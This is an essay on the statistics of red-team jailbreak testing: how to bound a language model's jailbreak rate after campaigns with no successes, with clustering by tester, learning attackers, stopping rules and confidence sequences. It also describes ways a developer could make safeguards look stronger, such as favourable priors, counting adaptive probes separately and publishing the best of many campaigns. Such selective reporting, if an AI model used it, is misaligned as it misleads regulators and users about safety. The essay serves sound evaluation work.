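Software engineers have worked on failure-free tests for decades. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions about the software and information about which inputs it will receive. Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who do not have a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among those consistent with these beliefs.

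Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied a problem that arose in licensing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The plan required its shutdown software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone fairly confident of the stronger claim could safely treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this inference is justified.

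Suppose that, before the invented campaign, an expert is 90% confident that the jailbreak rate is at most 0.05%, and will commit to nothing else. Among the priors consistent with that statement, we want the one that makes a success on the next attempt most likely after 1,000 failures. Bishop and colleagues prove that this prior puts 90% of its probability on 0.05%, the highest rate the statement allows, and the other 10% on a single higher rate. If that rate were very high, 1,000 failures would all but rule it out, and if it were close to 0.05%, it would barely raise the probability of a success. That probability is greatest when the higher rate is 0.154%.

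The chance of a clean campaign is 0.606 at the lower rate and 0.215 at the higher one, so the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(0.9 × 0.606 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.215 × 0.154%) / (0.9 × 0.606 + 0.1 × 0.215) = 0.054%.

Before the campaign, the worst-case expected jailbreak rate was 10%, because the expert left a 10% chance that the rate was above 0.05%, and it could then be as high as 100%. Ten failed attempts reduce the worst-case expected rate to 0.42%. It never drops below 0.05%, however many attempts fail, because the expert made no claim about lower rates.

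The result is about half the 0.1% that the uniform prior gives for the next attempt, even though it comes from the worst prior available. The difference comes from the expert's 90% confidence, which needs its own justification.

The worst prior also depends on the quantity of interest. For a 95% credible bound, the worst place for the 10% of prior probability above 0.05% is just above the bound, which gives a bound of 0.12%. If the expert were only 50% confident that the rate is at most 0.05%, the bound would be 0.34%, higher than the Clopper–Pearson bound. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another. They also point out that a pessimistic prior can produce an optimistic posterior, as happened above with the prior that put half its probability on zero and spread the rest up to 100%.

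Their own method keeps a stated prior weight on a zero failure rate and places the rest wherever it makes the prediction most pessimistic. With half the prior on zero and 1,000 clean attempts, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is at least 83%. For the next 10,000 it is at least 60%, and the worst case puts the other half of the prior at a rate of 0.03%. Spreading that half evenly gave 99.91%, so most of that confidence came from an unexamined assumption about how high the rate would be if it weren't zero.

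It is doubtful that a prior for a language model's jailbreak rate should put any weight on zero. Bishop and colleagues argue that an expert might believe that software is perfect if it is very simple and formally verified. They contrast this with software that is too complex to be correct but probably fails rarely. A large language model behind several filters looks much more like the second kind, although attempts from a narrow enough source could have a success rate of zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, try to support prior weight on zero with the operating record of earlier similar systems, but developers of jailbreak safeguards mostly don't have such a record.

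Conservatism can also greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses of some software will all succeed. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 failure-free tests. They then keep only part of the information in that prior: the probability that the failure rate per use lies in each of three ranges (up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above), but not how the probability is spread within each range. The worst prior that fits this description requires 46,861 tests, about ten times as many. With a tenfold increase, a red-team campaign planned for 50 testers would need 500.

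A developer can spread that burden over time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a scheme that Bishop and others call confidence bootstrapping, in which a vehicle maker deploys in stages. Early stages limit the risk, and failure-free driving in each stage tightens the conservative prediction for the next.

### A simulation of Bayesian intervals

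Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared Bayesian intervals with other methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the textbook interval. The researchers drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They computed intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

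The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than stated. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior came close to the stated level at every sample size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than stated, and Bowyer and colleagues consider them too wide. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score, and prefer Bayesian methods for comparing two models or for questions that come in groups.

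This advice suits the small benchmarks it was written for, on which a model might answer 70% of the questions correctly. It is less relevant to a campaign with no successes. Drawing the true rates from a uniform distribution favours the uniform prior, because a 95% credible interval has an average coverage of exactly 95% when the true rate is drawn from its prior. It also produces hardly any low rates, so out of 100 draws we'd expect only 0.3 to fall below 0.30%.

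To test true rates that came from somewhere other than the prior, Bowyer and colleagues drew them from distributions centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, and in another test fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the rates came from those distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide for small data sets, but the problem faded as the data grew. None of these tests comes near the rates in question here, since the closest is the fixed 95%, equivalent to a failure rate of 5%.

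When the true jailbreak rate is near zero, the two-sided Bayesian interval that the sample code returns can have zero coverage. After 1,000 failed jailbreak attempts and no successes, the interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%, because it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. If the true rate is 0.001%, the lower limit is above it whatever the campaign's outcome, so the interval never contains the true rate. The coverage of the one-sided upper bound from the same posterior never falls noticeably below 95%.

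### From the posterior to a release decision

Kaur shows how to use a posterior in a release decision. Suppose the safeguards are either unsafe or acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe model incurs a loss of L while delaying an acceptable one incurs a loss of 1. The expected loss from release is L times the posterior probability of "unsafe", and the expected loss from delay is the posterior probability of "acceptable". Release has the lower expected loss if the posterior odds on "unsafe" are below 1/L.

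The posterior odds are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the clean campaign's likelihood ratio for "unsafe" against "acceptable". The developer should therefore release only if this ratio is at most

1/(L × O₀).

If "unsafe" means a jailbreak rate of 0.3% and "acceptable" means 0.01%, the likelihood ratio for the invented campaign is 0.0496/0.9048, or 0.055. The clean result therefore divides the odds of "unsafe" against "acceptable" by about 18.

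| Probability of "unsafe" before | After the clean campaign | Release if a wrong release costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 164 times a needless delay |
| 50% | 5% | 18 times |
| 90% | 33% | 2 times |

A developer who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay can release on this evidence only if they were already at least 85% sure that the safeguards were acceptable. If they had started at even odds, they would need 1,586 clean attempts.

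Real decisions involve more than two possible rates, and the harm from a wrong release grows with the number of attempts users make and the severity of what they extract. A developer can account for this by averaging the harm over the whole posterior, but the result again depends on the prior. The average rate after a clean campaign is 0.10% under the uniform prior and 0.05% under the Jeffreys prior, so the Jeffreys prior gives half the expected harm.

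The threshold at least lets a regulator and a developer separate disagreements about L, which concern values and costs, from disagreements about O₀, which concern the safeguards. Kaur wants both numbers published alongside the result.

### Who chooses the prior

Developers gain from a low bound, and they choose their own priors. A company that put 2% of its prior probability on a rate of zero and spread the rest evenly could announce a 95% credible bound of zero after the invented campaign, without any calculation error. Few readers would ask about the prior. Neyman's bound gives developers less freedom to do this, because two statisticians with the same count and confidence level will get the same Clopper–Pearson figure.

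The usual remedy is to publish results for several priors. This resembles what Salako and Muhammad call robust Bayesian analysis, which examines the gap between the highest and lowest results from a set of priors. For the invented campaign, the results range from zero to 0.30%, and the report should state that 1,000 attempts cannot close this gap. After three successes, the same priors give 0.70% to 0.77%, so the choice of prior makes little difference.

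A developer could still pick a flattering set of priors, but this would be harder if the developer and an outside reviewer agreed on the set before testing and the reviewer chose at least one of the priors. The report could also state what each prior implied before testing, such as the probability of a jailbreak rate below 0.1%. This probability is 0.1% under the uniform prior, 2% under the Jeffreys prior and just over 50% under the prior with half its weight on zero. Readers who know how quickly testers broke the previous version can judge which of these is reasonable, and if they reject all three they can apply their own prior to the published counts.

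## When attempts share a tester, a method or a prompt

All the bounds calculated so far, whatever their prior or interpretation, treat the 1,000 attempts as independent. Suppose instead that one in 50 of the people the organisers could recruit can jailbreak the model on half of their tries, and the rest never can. The jailbreak rate is then 1%. If the attempts were independent, only about one campaign in 23,000 would find no jailbreaks at that rate. But if the organisers recruit 50 people at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them can jailbreak the model, in which case the campaign finds nothing.

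### Why attempts resemble each other

One cause is that testers differ in skill. Kahn reports Gray Swan's chief executive as saying that attacks on AI agents now take much more technical expertise than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are able and willing to make them. A campaign that recruits from a small pool may have a few testers who can succeed often and many who rarely can.

Attempts that share a method also tend to succeed or fail together, because a filter that recognises the method may block every variation of it. The same applies to prompts written from one template.

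Repeated samples of a single input are the most alike, though the 100-try experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed that they aren't identical. They can still be very similar. Kaur notes that in Anthropic's test of Claude 2, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were disrupted, while at most 1.2% of all responses in the test were flagged.

### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

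The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts from the same group, such as two attempts by one tester. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if all of a tester's attempts succeed or fail together. When one attempt succeeds, the chance that another attempt by the same tester also succeeds is

p + ρ(1 − p).

With a jailbreak rate of 0.1% and a correlation ρ of only 0.1, one success makes a second about a hundred times more likely, raising its chance to 10.1%. In the example with the rare experts, that chance is 50% and ρ is 0.49.

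Correlation makes the number of successes vary more from campaign to campaign. If each tester makes m attempts, the variance of the total is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is 2.9 for 20 attempts per tester and ρ = 0.1, and Kaur gives 3.4 for groups of 25. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is 1,000/2.9, or about 345, for the invented campaign.

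### The beta-binomial bound

To compute an upper bound, we need the probability of a clean campaign, which requires a model of how testers differ. The beta-binomial model draws each tester's success rate from a Beta(a, b) distribution and treats the tester's attempts as independent given that rate. The average rate is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation between two attempts by the same tester is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

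Write M for a + b, which equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that a tester's first attempt fails is 1 − p. Each failure suggests that this tester's personal rate is low, so after j failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped to pM/(M + j). The chance that all m attempts fail is therefore the product

(1 − p) × (1 − pM/(M + 1)) × … × (1 − pM/(M + m − 1)).

Raising this to the power of 50 gives the chance that all 50 testers fail on every attempt, and the 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance equals 5%. For ρ = 0.1, M is 9 and the bound is 0.55%. At that rate, a tester has a 94.2% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

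Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use an equivalent formula for repeated attempts at the same harmful request, where each request has its own success rate. They report that for common attack methods the fitted a is often below 1 and b below 2, which implies a ρ above 0.25 between attempts at the same request. If the invented campaign had consisted of 20 attempts at each of 50 requests, ρ = 0.25 would put the bound at 0.91%.

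The table gives the beta-binomial bound for the invented campaign, next to the bound from putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula.

| ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Effective sample size | Binomial bound from that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 0.33% | 840 | 0.36% |
| 0.1 | 0.55% | 345 | 0.87% |
| 0.2 | 0.79% | 208 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 95 | 3.1% |
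| 1 | 5.8% | 50 | 5.8% |

Correlation also affects how organisers should divide a larger number of attempts among testers. Suppose they can run 10,000 attempts and ρ is 0.1. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound is 0.055% with 500 testers making 20 attempts each, but 0.21% with the original 50 testers making 200 each, because each tester's later attempts add little information to the earlier ones.

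### Why a smaller sample size gives a different answer

At ρ = 0.1 the effective sample size gives a bound of 0.87%, well above the 0.55% from the full beta-binomial model. Under that model, if the jailbreak rate were 0.87%, the chance of a clean campaign would be 0.9%, not 5%.

The two methods differ because the design effect describes the variance of the number of successes, whereas the bound after a clean campaign depends only on the chance of having none. Five successes by one tester add far more to the variance than one success by each of five testers, but either outcome means the campaign isn't clean. At a rate of 0.55% and ρ = 0.1, a campaign would average 5.5 successes, spread over about three of the 50 testers. Because the variance depends on how many successes each tester has, the design effect overstates how much this bunching raises the chance of a clean campaign.

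Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic. The Clopper–Pearson method needs a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is usually not a whole number and does not count trials. Kaur recommends publishing the exact bound for the actual counts and, separately, a bound from a model of the clustering.

The beta-binomial bound has its own weakness because it assumes that personal rates follow a Beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution could not fit its per-request success rates, because some requests succeeded on nearly every try while many others succeeded rarely or never.

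The worst case shows how much the shape of the distribution matters. Among all distributions with the same p and ρ, the one that makes a clean campaign most likely has two kinds of tester, those who can never succeed and a minority who share one higher rate, like the rare experts in the opening example. The bound is then 0.69% at ρ = 0.1, and 3.0% at ρ = 0.5, where the Beta distribution gave 1.7%. Organisers who are confident about ρ but not about the shape can use these higher figures. In this campaign, the effective sample size happens to give a bound at least as high as the worst case at every ρ in the table, so it is a crude but cautious shortcut.

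### A clean campaign cannot show how strong the clustering is

All of these bounds require a value for ρ, and we can't estimate one from a campaign with no successes. To estimate ρ, a statistician compares how much success varies between testers with how much it varies within each tester's attempts. If every tester has 0 successes in 20 attempts, there is no variation of either kind, and a jailbreak rate of zero fits the data perfectly whether ρ is 0 or 0.9.

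The usual correction for clustered benchmarks doesn't work here either. It adds a term for pairs of outcomes in the same group to the ordinary standard error, and both are zero when every attempt fails. The organisers therefore have to get ρ from outside the campaign or find a bound that doesn't need it.

If testers broke a previous version of the model in an earlier campaign, their results can help estimate ρ. With enough successes, the estimate can be good. Feng and colleagues simulated 159 requests with an average success rate of about 9%. Ten attempts per request gave much better estimates of a and b than five, and 50 were nearly as good as 1,000.

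Records of well-defended models contain far fewer successes. Suppose the earlier campaign, with 5 successes in 1,000 attempts, also had 50 testers. If five different testers had one success each, a simple estimate of ρ is about zero, and the bound for the new version would be 0.30%. If one tester had all five, the estimate is 0.21, and the bound would be about 0.8%. This difference depends only on how five successes are divided among the testers.

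The old value may also be wrong for the new version. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes. If patching removes the jailbreaks that anyone could find and leaves those that take rare skill, p falls and ρ rises.

**The same testers against an unprotected model.** Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to be capable of the harmful output. This is mainly meant to show how often the testers succeed when there is something to find, but it would also produce plenty of successes from which to estimate ρ.

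But testers may differ much less on an easy target than on a hard one. Suppose half of them succeed on 90% of attempts against the unprotected model and the other half on 98%. That gives a ρ of only 0.03. Against the protected model, one tester in 50 from the same group might succeed half the time while the rest never do, which gives a ρ of 0.49 and a true rate of 1%. Using 0.03 would produce an upper bound of 0.38%, well below that rate. A control is still useful when it shows a large ρ, which is a clear warning against assuming independence on the protected model.

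The organisers can avoid estimating ρ by counting each tester as one trial, which gives the 5.8% bound on the chance that a tester succeeds at least once in 20 attempts. The average success rate per attempt can't be higher than that chance, so 5.8% is also a valid bound on p. It holds for any ρ and any distribution of skill, and even if testers learn between attempts.

However, the bound is nearly twenty times as high as 0.30%, and extra attempts by the same people don't lower it. The organisers would need about 1,000 testers to get it down to 0.30%. The bound also assumes that the testers are independent. If all 50 had relied on the same five methods, and each method worked either for everyone who used it or for no one, the campaign would in effect contain five independent trials and the bound would be 45%.

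For a safety claim, the tester-level bound seems the best of the three when the testers worked separately, because it relies least on guesses about ρ. A developer who quotes a smaller figure should also state the assumed ρ and the evidence for it. Reporting 0.55% without stating the assumption that ρ = 0.1 would be little better than reporting 0.30%.

### Bayesian and fiducial versions of the problem

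A Bayesian can treat ρ as a second unknown and give it a prior. Bowyer and colleagues do this for benchmarks whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Their hierarchical model has a uniform prior for the overall rate and beta-binomial counts within each group. Their clustering parameter, d, is the M defined above, so ρ = 1/(d + 1). They give d an exponential prior with a mean of 1.

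In their simulations, this was the only method that reached the stated coverage at every sample size. The clustered standard error fell short, as did methods that ignored the groups. However, the simulated data came from the same priors as the analysis, as in their simpler test.

Their prior for d implies a 63% probability that ρ is above 0.5. That may be reasonable for reading comprehension, but they didn't choose it for jailbreak testers. For the invented campaign, it gives a 95% credible bound of about 3.3%. A prior that concentrates ρ near 0.01 would give about 0.33%, so the choice of prior for a parameter that few readers will notice changes the bound tenfold.

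Under this prior, the probability that ρ is above 0.5 rises from 63% to 81% after the clean result, even though the campaign did not measure ρ directly. The uniform prior for the jailbreak rate gives high rates substantial probability, and at a high rate, a campaign with no successes is much more likely if attempts are strongly clustered. A reader who expected a low rate from the start would learn almost nothing about ρ.

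Conservative Bayesian inference can also allow for doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each outcome may depend on the one before. The model ranges from full independence to complete dependence, where every test repeats the first one's outcome and any number of clean tests counts as one. The assessor's stated doubt about independence becomes one more constraint on the worst-case prior. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

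A simplified version for the invented campaign shows why. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the 1,000 attempts are independent, gives a 1% probability that they are all copies of a single trial, and spreads belief about p evenly from 0 to 1%. The average chance of a clean campaign is 10% if the attempts are independent and 99.5% if they are copies. After the clean result, the probability that they are copies rises from 1% to 9%, and the 95% bound is 0.51% instead of 0.30%. If the reader instead spreads belief about p evenly from 0 to 100%, the probability of copies rises to 83% and the bound to 76%.

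One success among the 1,000 attempts would have ruled out the copies and made the bound 0.47% under either prior. The clean campaign therefore gives this reader a higher bound than one success would have. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also report the odd result that, in some scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A mixed record at least shows that the tests can have different outcomes.

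The fiducial argument has the same gap. For any fixed ρ, it turns the beta-binomial probability of a clean campaign into a distribution for p, with a 95% point of 0.30% at ρ = 0, 0.55% at ρ = 0.1 and 5.8% at ρ = 1. When p and ρ are both unknown, each set of random numbers is compatible with every ρ and a range of rates for each. Someone has to choose a point from that region, and the campaign's results don't inform the choice.

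### Independence in Gray Swan's November contest

A contest with many successes can show whether attempts cluster in practice. In Gray Swan's November contest, Hazard Hunt, 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers succeeded at all. The tracker's totals for the company's Arena platform since September 2024 are 19 contests, 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports that an earlier contest, run with the UK AI Security Institute, had nearly 2,000 testers and 1.8 million attempts.

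In Hazard Hunt, 3,329 of the 4,508 testers (74%) never succeeded, although testers sent an average of 1,264 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a tester who sent that many would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of never succeeding. If all testers had sent the same number of messages, practically all of them should have succeeded at least once.

Differences between the models can't alone explain why so many testers finished without a break. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest break rate, 0.3%, and a tester who sent 1,264 messages to that model alone would have had only a 2% chance of getting no breaks. If all the testers had sent the same number of messages, a beta-binomial model would need a ρ of about 0.39 to produce that many testers without a break. At that value, the invented campaign's bound would be 1.3%.

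But testers in open contests don't all make the same effort. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with 504 registered participants, of whom 217 were active. Someone who sends ten messages at a 2.8% success rate has a 76% chance of no break, and someone who sends 25 has about a 50% chance. If many people tried the contest briefly and left, many testers would have no breaks even if every message were independent.

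If attempts were independent, effort would have to be very uneven for the expected number of testers with a break to be only 1,179. A tester who sent at least 100 messages would have at least a 94% chance of a break, so at most about 1,255 testers could have sent that many. The other 3,250 or so, 72% of the total, would each have sent fewer than 100 messages, and the active group would have averaged more than 4,000.

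This is possible, so the published totals don't disprove independence, but they do rule out independence combined with roughly equal effort. I suspect that uneven effort and uneven skill both played a part, but the totals aren't enough to separate them. Gray Swan could settle much of the question by publishing the number of messages and breaks for each anonymous tester and model.

### What to record

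Organisers can't work out afterwards which attempts shared a tester, a method or a prompt if nobody recorded it. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by developers and found that none reported how the outcomes depended on each other.

For each attempt, the log should include the tester's anonymous code, the task, the prompt family, the broad type of method and the time. If testers send the same input several times, the log should number the responses and link them to that input. The organisers should list how many attempts each tester made, including testers who gave up after two, and note who worked together or shared ideas. A statistician can then compare clustering by tester with clustering by method or prompt.

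If one tester handles all the chemistry tasks and another all the cybersecurity tasks, nobody can separate the testers' skill from the difficulty of the subjects. Analysts can estimate the two separately if several testers attempt each task and each tester attempts several kinds of task.

Organisers should record partial successes in a separate column, because a campaign with no jailbreaks may still contain attempts that got past the model's refusal and failed at the output filter. If there were 40 such attempts and three testers made all of them, the organisers have direct evidence of clustering at the first layer of defence. Full jailbreaks could be more or less clustered, since the output filter may stop some methods and not others. But a ρ estimated from these partial successes is at least based on the right testers and the current safeguards.

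## When attackers learn, testing stops on a result or safeguards change

A tester who learns from failed attempts changes the jailbreak rate during the campaign. Suppose the first 900 attempts of the invented campaign had practically no chance of success, but taught the testers enough about the safeguards to give each later attempt a 2% chance. There would still be a 13% chance that the last 100 attempts all failed. If they did, the organisers would report a bound of 0.30%, although the next attempt would have a 2% chance of success.

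### Attackers who learn

A clean campaign does give a bound when attackers learn, but only on the attempts they have already made. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on. The probability of a clean campaign is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀₀₀).

For a given average of these chances, the product is greatest when they are all equal. If the average were above 0.30%, fewer than 5% of campaigns would be clean. In the example the average is 0.2%, so the bound of 0.30% holds for the average. It doesn't apply to attempt 1,001, because the early failed attempts came from testers who knew less. The last 100 attempts alone would support a weaker bound of 3.0%, and in practice nobody knows when the testers' skill changed.

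One solution is to treat the whole adaptive campaign as a single trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. To get a second, the organisers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks that if evaluators misuse the statistics in their own favour, they are most likely to do it by counting the probes separately.

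As before, one clean campaign only gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. After twenty independent clean campaigns, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 clean campaigns, or 59,000 attempts if each campaign had 1,000. That bound sounds much worse than 0.30%, but it applies to a much more capable attacker.

Clean campaigns are also weak evidence if the team breaks nearly every model. In one of Kaur's examples, a team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time. Five clean campaigns by this team divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 7.6. In the earlier example, where those rates were 90% and 10%, a single clean campaign divides the odds by nine.

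### When stopping depends on the result

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and only the last one succeeds. If the organisers had fixed the number of attempts at 1,000, the Neyman bound is 0.47%, as for any campaign with one success in 1,000. If they had planned to stop at the first success, the number of attempts is the random quantity. High rates make a long wait unlikely, so the bound is the rate at which a wait of at least 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance. The first 999 attempts must all fail, which gives

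(1 − p)^999 = 0.05,

or p = 0.30%. The same thousand results therefore support two different bounds, depending on what the organisers would have done if an earlier attempt had succeeded.

A Bayesian gets the same posterior in both cases. The probability of the result is p × (1 − p)^999 under the second plan and 1,000 times that under the first, where the one success could have come on any of the 1,000 attempts. The factor of 1,000 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible bound is 0.47% under either plan.

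Under the likelihood principle, which generalises this, two results provide the same evidence about the unknown rate if the ratio of their probabilities is the same at every value of that rate. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) presents Allan Birnbaum's 1962 argument for the principle. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two plans the organisers follow.

- Once we know which plan they followed, the evidence is whatever that plan alone would have provided. The plan they didn't follow is irrelevant.
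- Suppose we learn only that one of two things happened: one success in a fixed 1,000 attempts, or a first success on attempt 1,000. The chance that it was the first is 1,000/1,001 whatever the jailbreak rate. Finding out which one happened therefore tells us nothing about the rate, so the two results are equally informative.

Together, these premises imply that the result provides the same evidence under either plan, with or without a coin toss. Berger and Wolpert think nothing in statistics is as obvious as the first premise, and the second is the standard sufficiency principle. They admit that the conclusion is extremely radical for classical statistics because it makes confidence bounds irrelevant as measures of evidence.

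Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, disputes the proof. Mayo argues that nobody can apply both premises to the same result, because the second holds for inferences that average over both plans, while the first forbids such averaging once we know the plan. A reply, *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), objects that Mayo's version of the first premise isn't Birnbaum's. Birnbaum eventually turned against the principle because it gave no control over the probability of misleading conclusions.

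Mayo argues that inference must account for how often a method would go wrong, which depends on the stopping rule. Suppose organisers keep testing until the Clopper–Pearson bound falls below 0.30%, and can make at most about 2,600 attempts. They can stop after 998 attempts with no success, about 1,580 with one, 2,100 with two or 2,580 with three. If the true rate is 0.30%, each of these checks has a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too low. The chance that at least one does is about 11%.

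The credible bound from a uniform prior would be too low about as often. A Bayesian can reply that 95% coverage only has to hold on average over the prior. David Cox said, in a discussion published in 1962 in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, that Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule because they are answering a somewhat different question.

However, this reply depends on the prior being right. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, found that a wrong prior does more damage in repeated use when the stopping point depends on the data. The statistics blog post *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which one combination of stopping rule and prior produces credible intervals that are certain to exclude the true value.

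Some Bayesian methods also depend on the sampling plan. The Jeffreys prior, for example, is derived from the plan, so it changes when the plan does. When the first success comes on attempt 1,000, this prior gives an upper bound of 0.39% if the number of attempts was fixed at 1,000 and 0.30% if testing was to stop at the first success.

The frequentist method can also give nearly the same bound for results that few developers would find equally reassuring. Suppose organisers plan to stop at the first success or after 1,000 attempts, whichever comes first. A campaign with no successes gives a bound of 0.2991%, and one with a success on the last attempt gives 0.2994%. Still, a developer who chooses both the stopping rule and the prior can influence a credible bound in two ways, so a regulator has good reason to want a guarantee that accounts for stopping.

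### A bound that holds at every moment

A confidence sequence gives a bound after every attempt, with at least a 95% chance that none of the bounds is too low. Organisers can look at the results whenever they like and stop or continue for any reason. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (Pace and Salvan, 2020) describes a version that Herbert Robbins developed in the 1960s.

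To test a candidate rate p, compute the probability of the observed sequence of successes and failures in two ways. At the candidate rate it is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Averaged evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, it is 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)]. The ratio of the average to the candidate's probability is

R = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)].

If the candidate is the true rate, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Each sequence of results that ends when R first reaches 20 has a probability at the candidate rate that is at most one twentieth of its average probability. No two of these sequences can happen in the same campaign, so their average probabilities add up to at most 1, and their probabilities at the candidate rate add up to at most 5%.

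In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) explain such ratios as winnings. A statistician starts with one dollar and bets against the candidate rate. If that rate is the true one, the bets are fair and the statistician is unlikely ever to reach $20. In the invented campaign, betting against 1% turns the dollar into $23, which rules out 1%, but betting against 0.5% leaves only 15 cents, so 0.5% remains possible.

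For a campaign with no successes, setting R equal to 20 gives the upper bound

U = 1 − [0.05/(n + 1)]^(1/n).

| Clean attempts | Bound for a fixed n | Bound valid at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.12% |

The higher bound protects against a large error. Pace and Salvan simulated 10,000 long series of trials with a true success rate of 90% and computed an ordinary 95% interval at every sample size from 100 to 4,000. In 41% of the series, at least one interval missed the true rate. In 12%, two intervals from the same series didn't overlap.

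The method also connects the Neyman and Bayesian approaches. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build confidence sequences from the ratio of the prior to the posterior at the true value. With a uniform prior, the 0.99% bound is the rate at which the posterior density has fallen to one twentieth of the prior density. Calculating the bound requires only the likelihood and the prior, not the stopping rule, yet the bound has a Neyman guarantee under every stopping rule.

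At low rates, the bound depends heavily on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers. Its formula uses the same margin of error at every observed rate, and would give a bound of 5.5% after 1,000 clean attempts. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) includes one-sided versions, which average only over rates on one side of the candidate. Averaging evenly over the rates below the candidate lowers the bound for the invented campaign from 0.99% to 0.45%. Organisers have to choose the version before testing.

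Testers can even keep the 0.30% bound if they promise to end the count at the first successful attack. They may then stop a campaign with no successes whenever they like, because the bound can be too low only after a run of failed attacks that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. They need the higher bounds if they want to continue after a success.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require each attempt to have the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The attempts needn't otherwise be independent, so an attacker may choose each prompt in light of earlier responses, provided that this doesn't change the chance of success. An attacker who is learning violates this condition. So does a campaign with testers of unequal skill, because a tester who has failed often is less likely to succeed on the next attempt. A confidence sequence therefore allows organisers to stop testing based on the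 results, but its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who improve.

Evaluators already use these methods for ordinary benchmarks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to choose which questions to ask a new model, and maintains a valid interval for the new model's accuracy throughout.

### Clean campaigns chosen from many

A developer can also look repeatedly by running several campaigns and publishing the best. If the true jailbreak rate is 0.30%, a campaign of 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of producing no successes. With twenty independent campaigns, the chance that at least one produces no successes is 64%. The developer could then truthfully report, for that campaign, no successes in 1,000 attempts and an upper bound of 0.30%.

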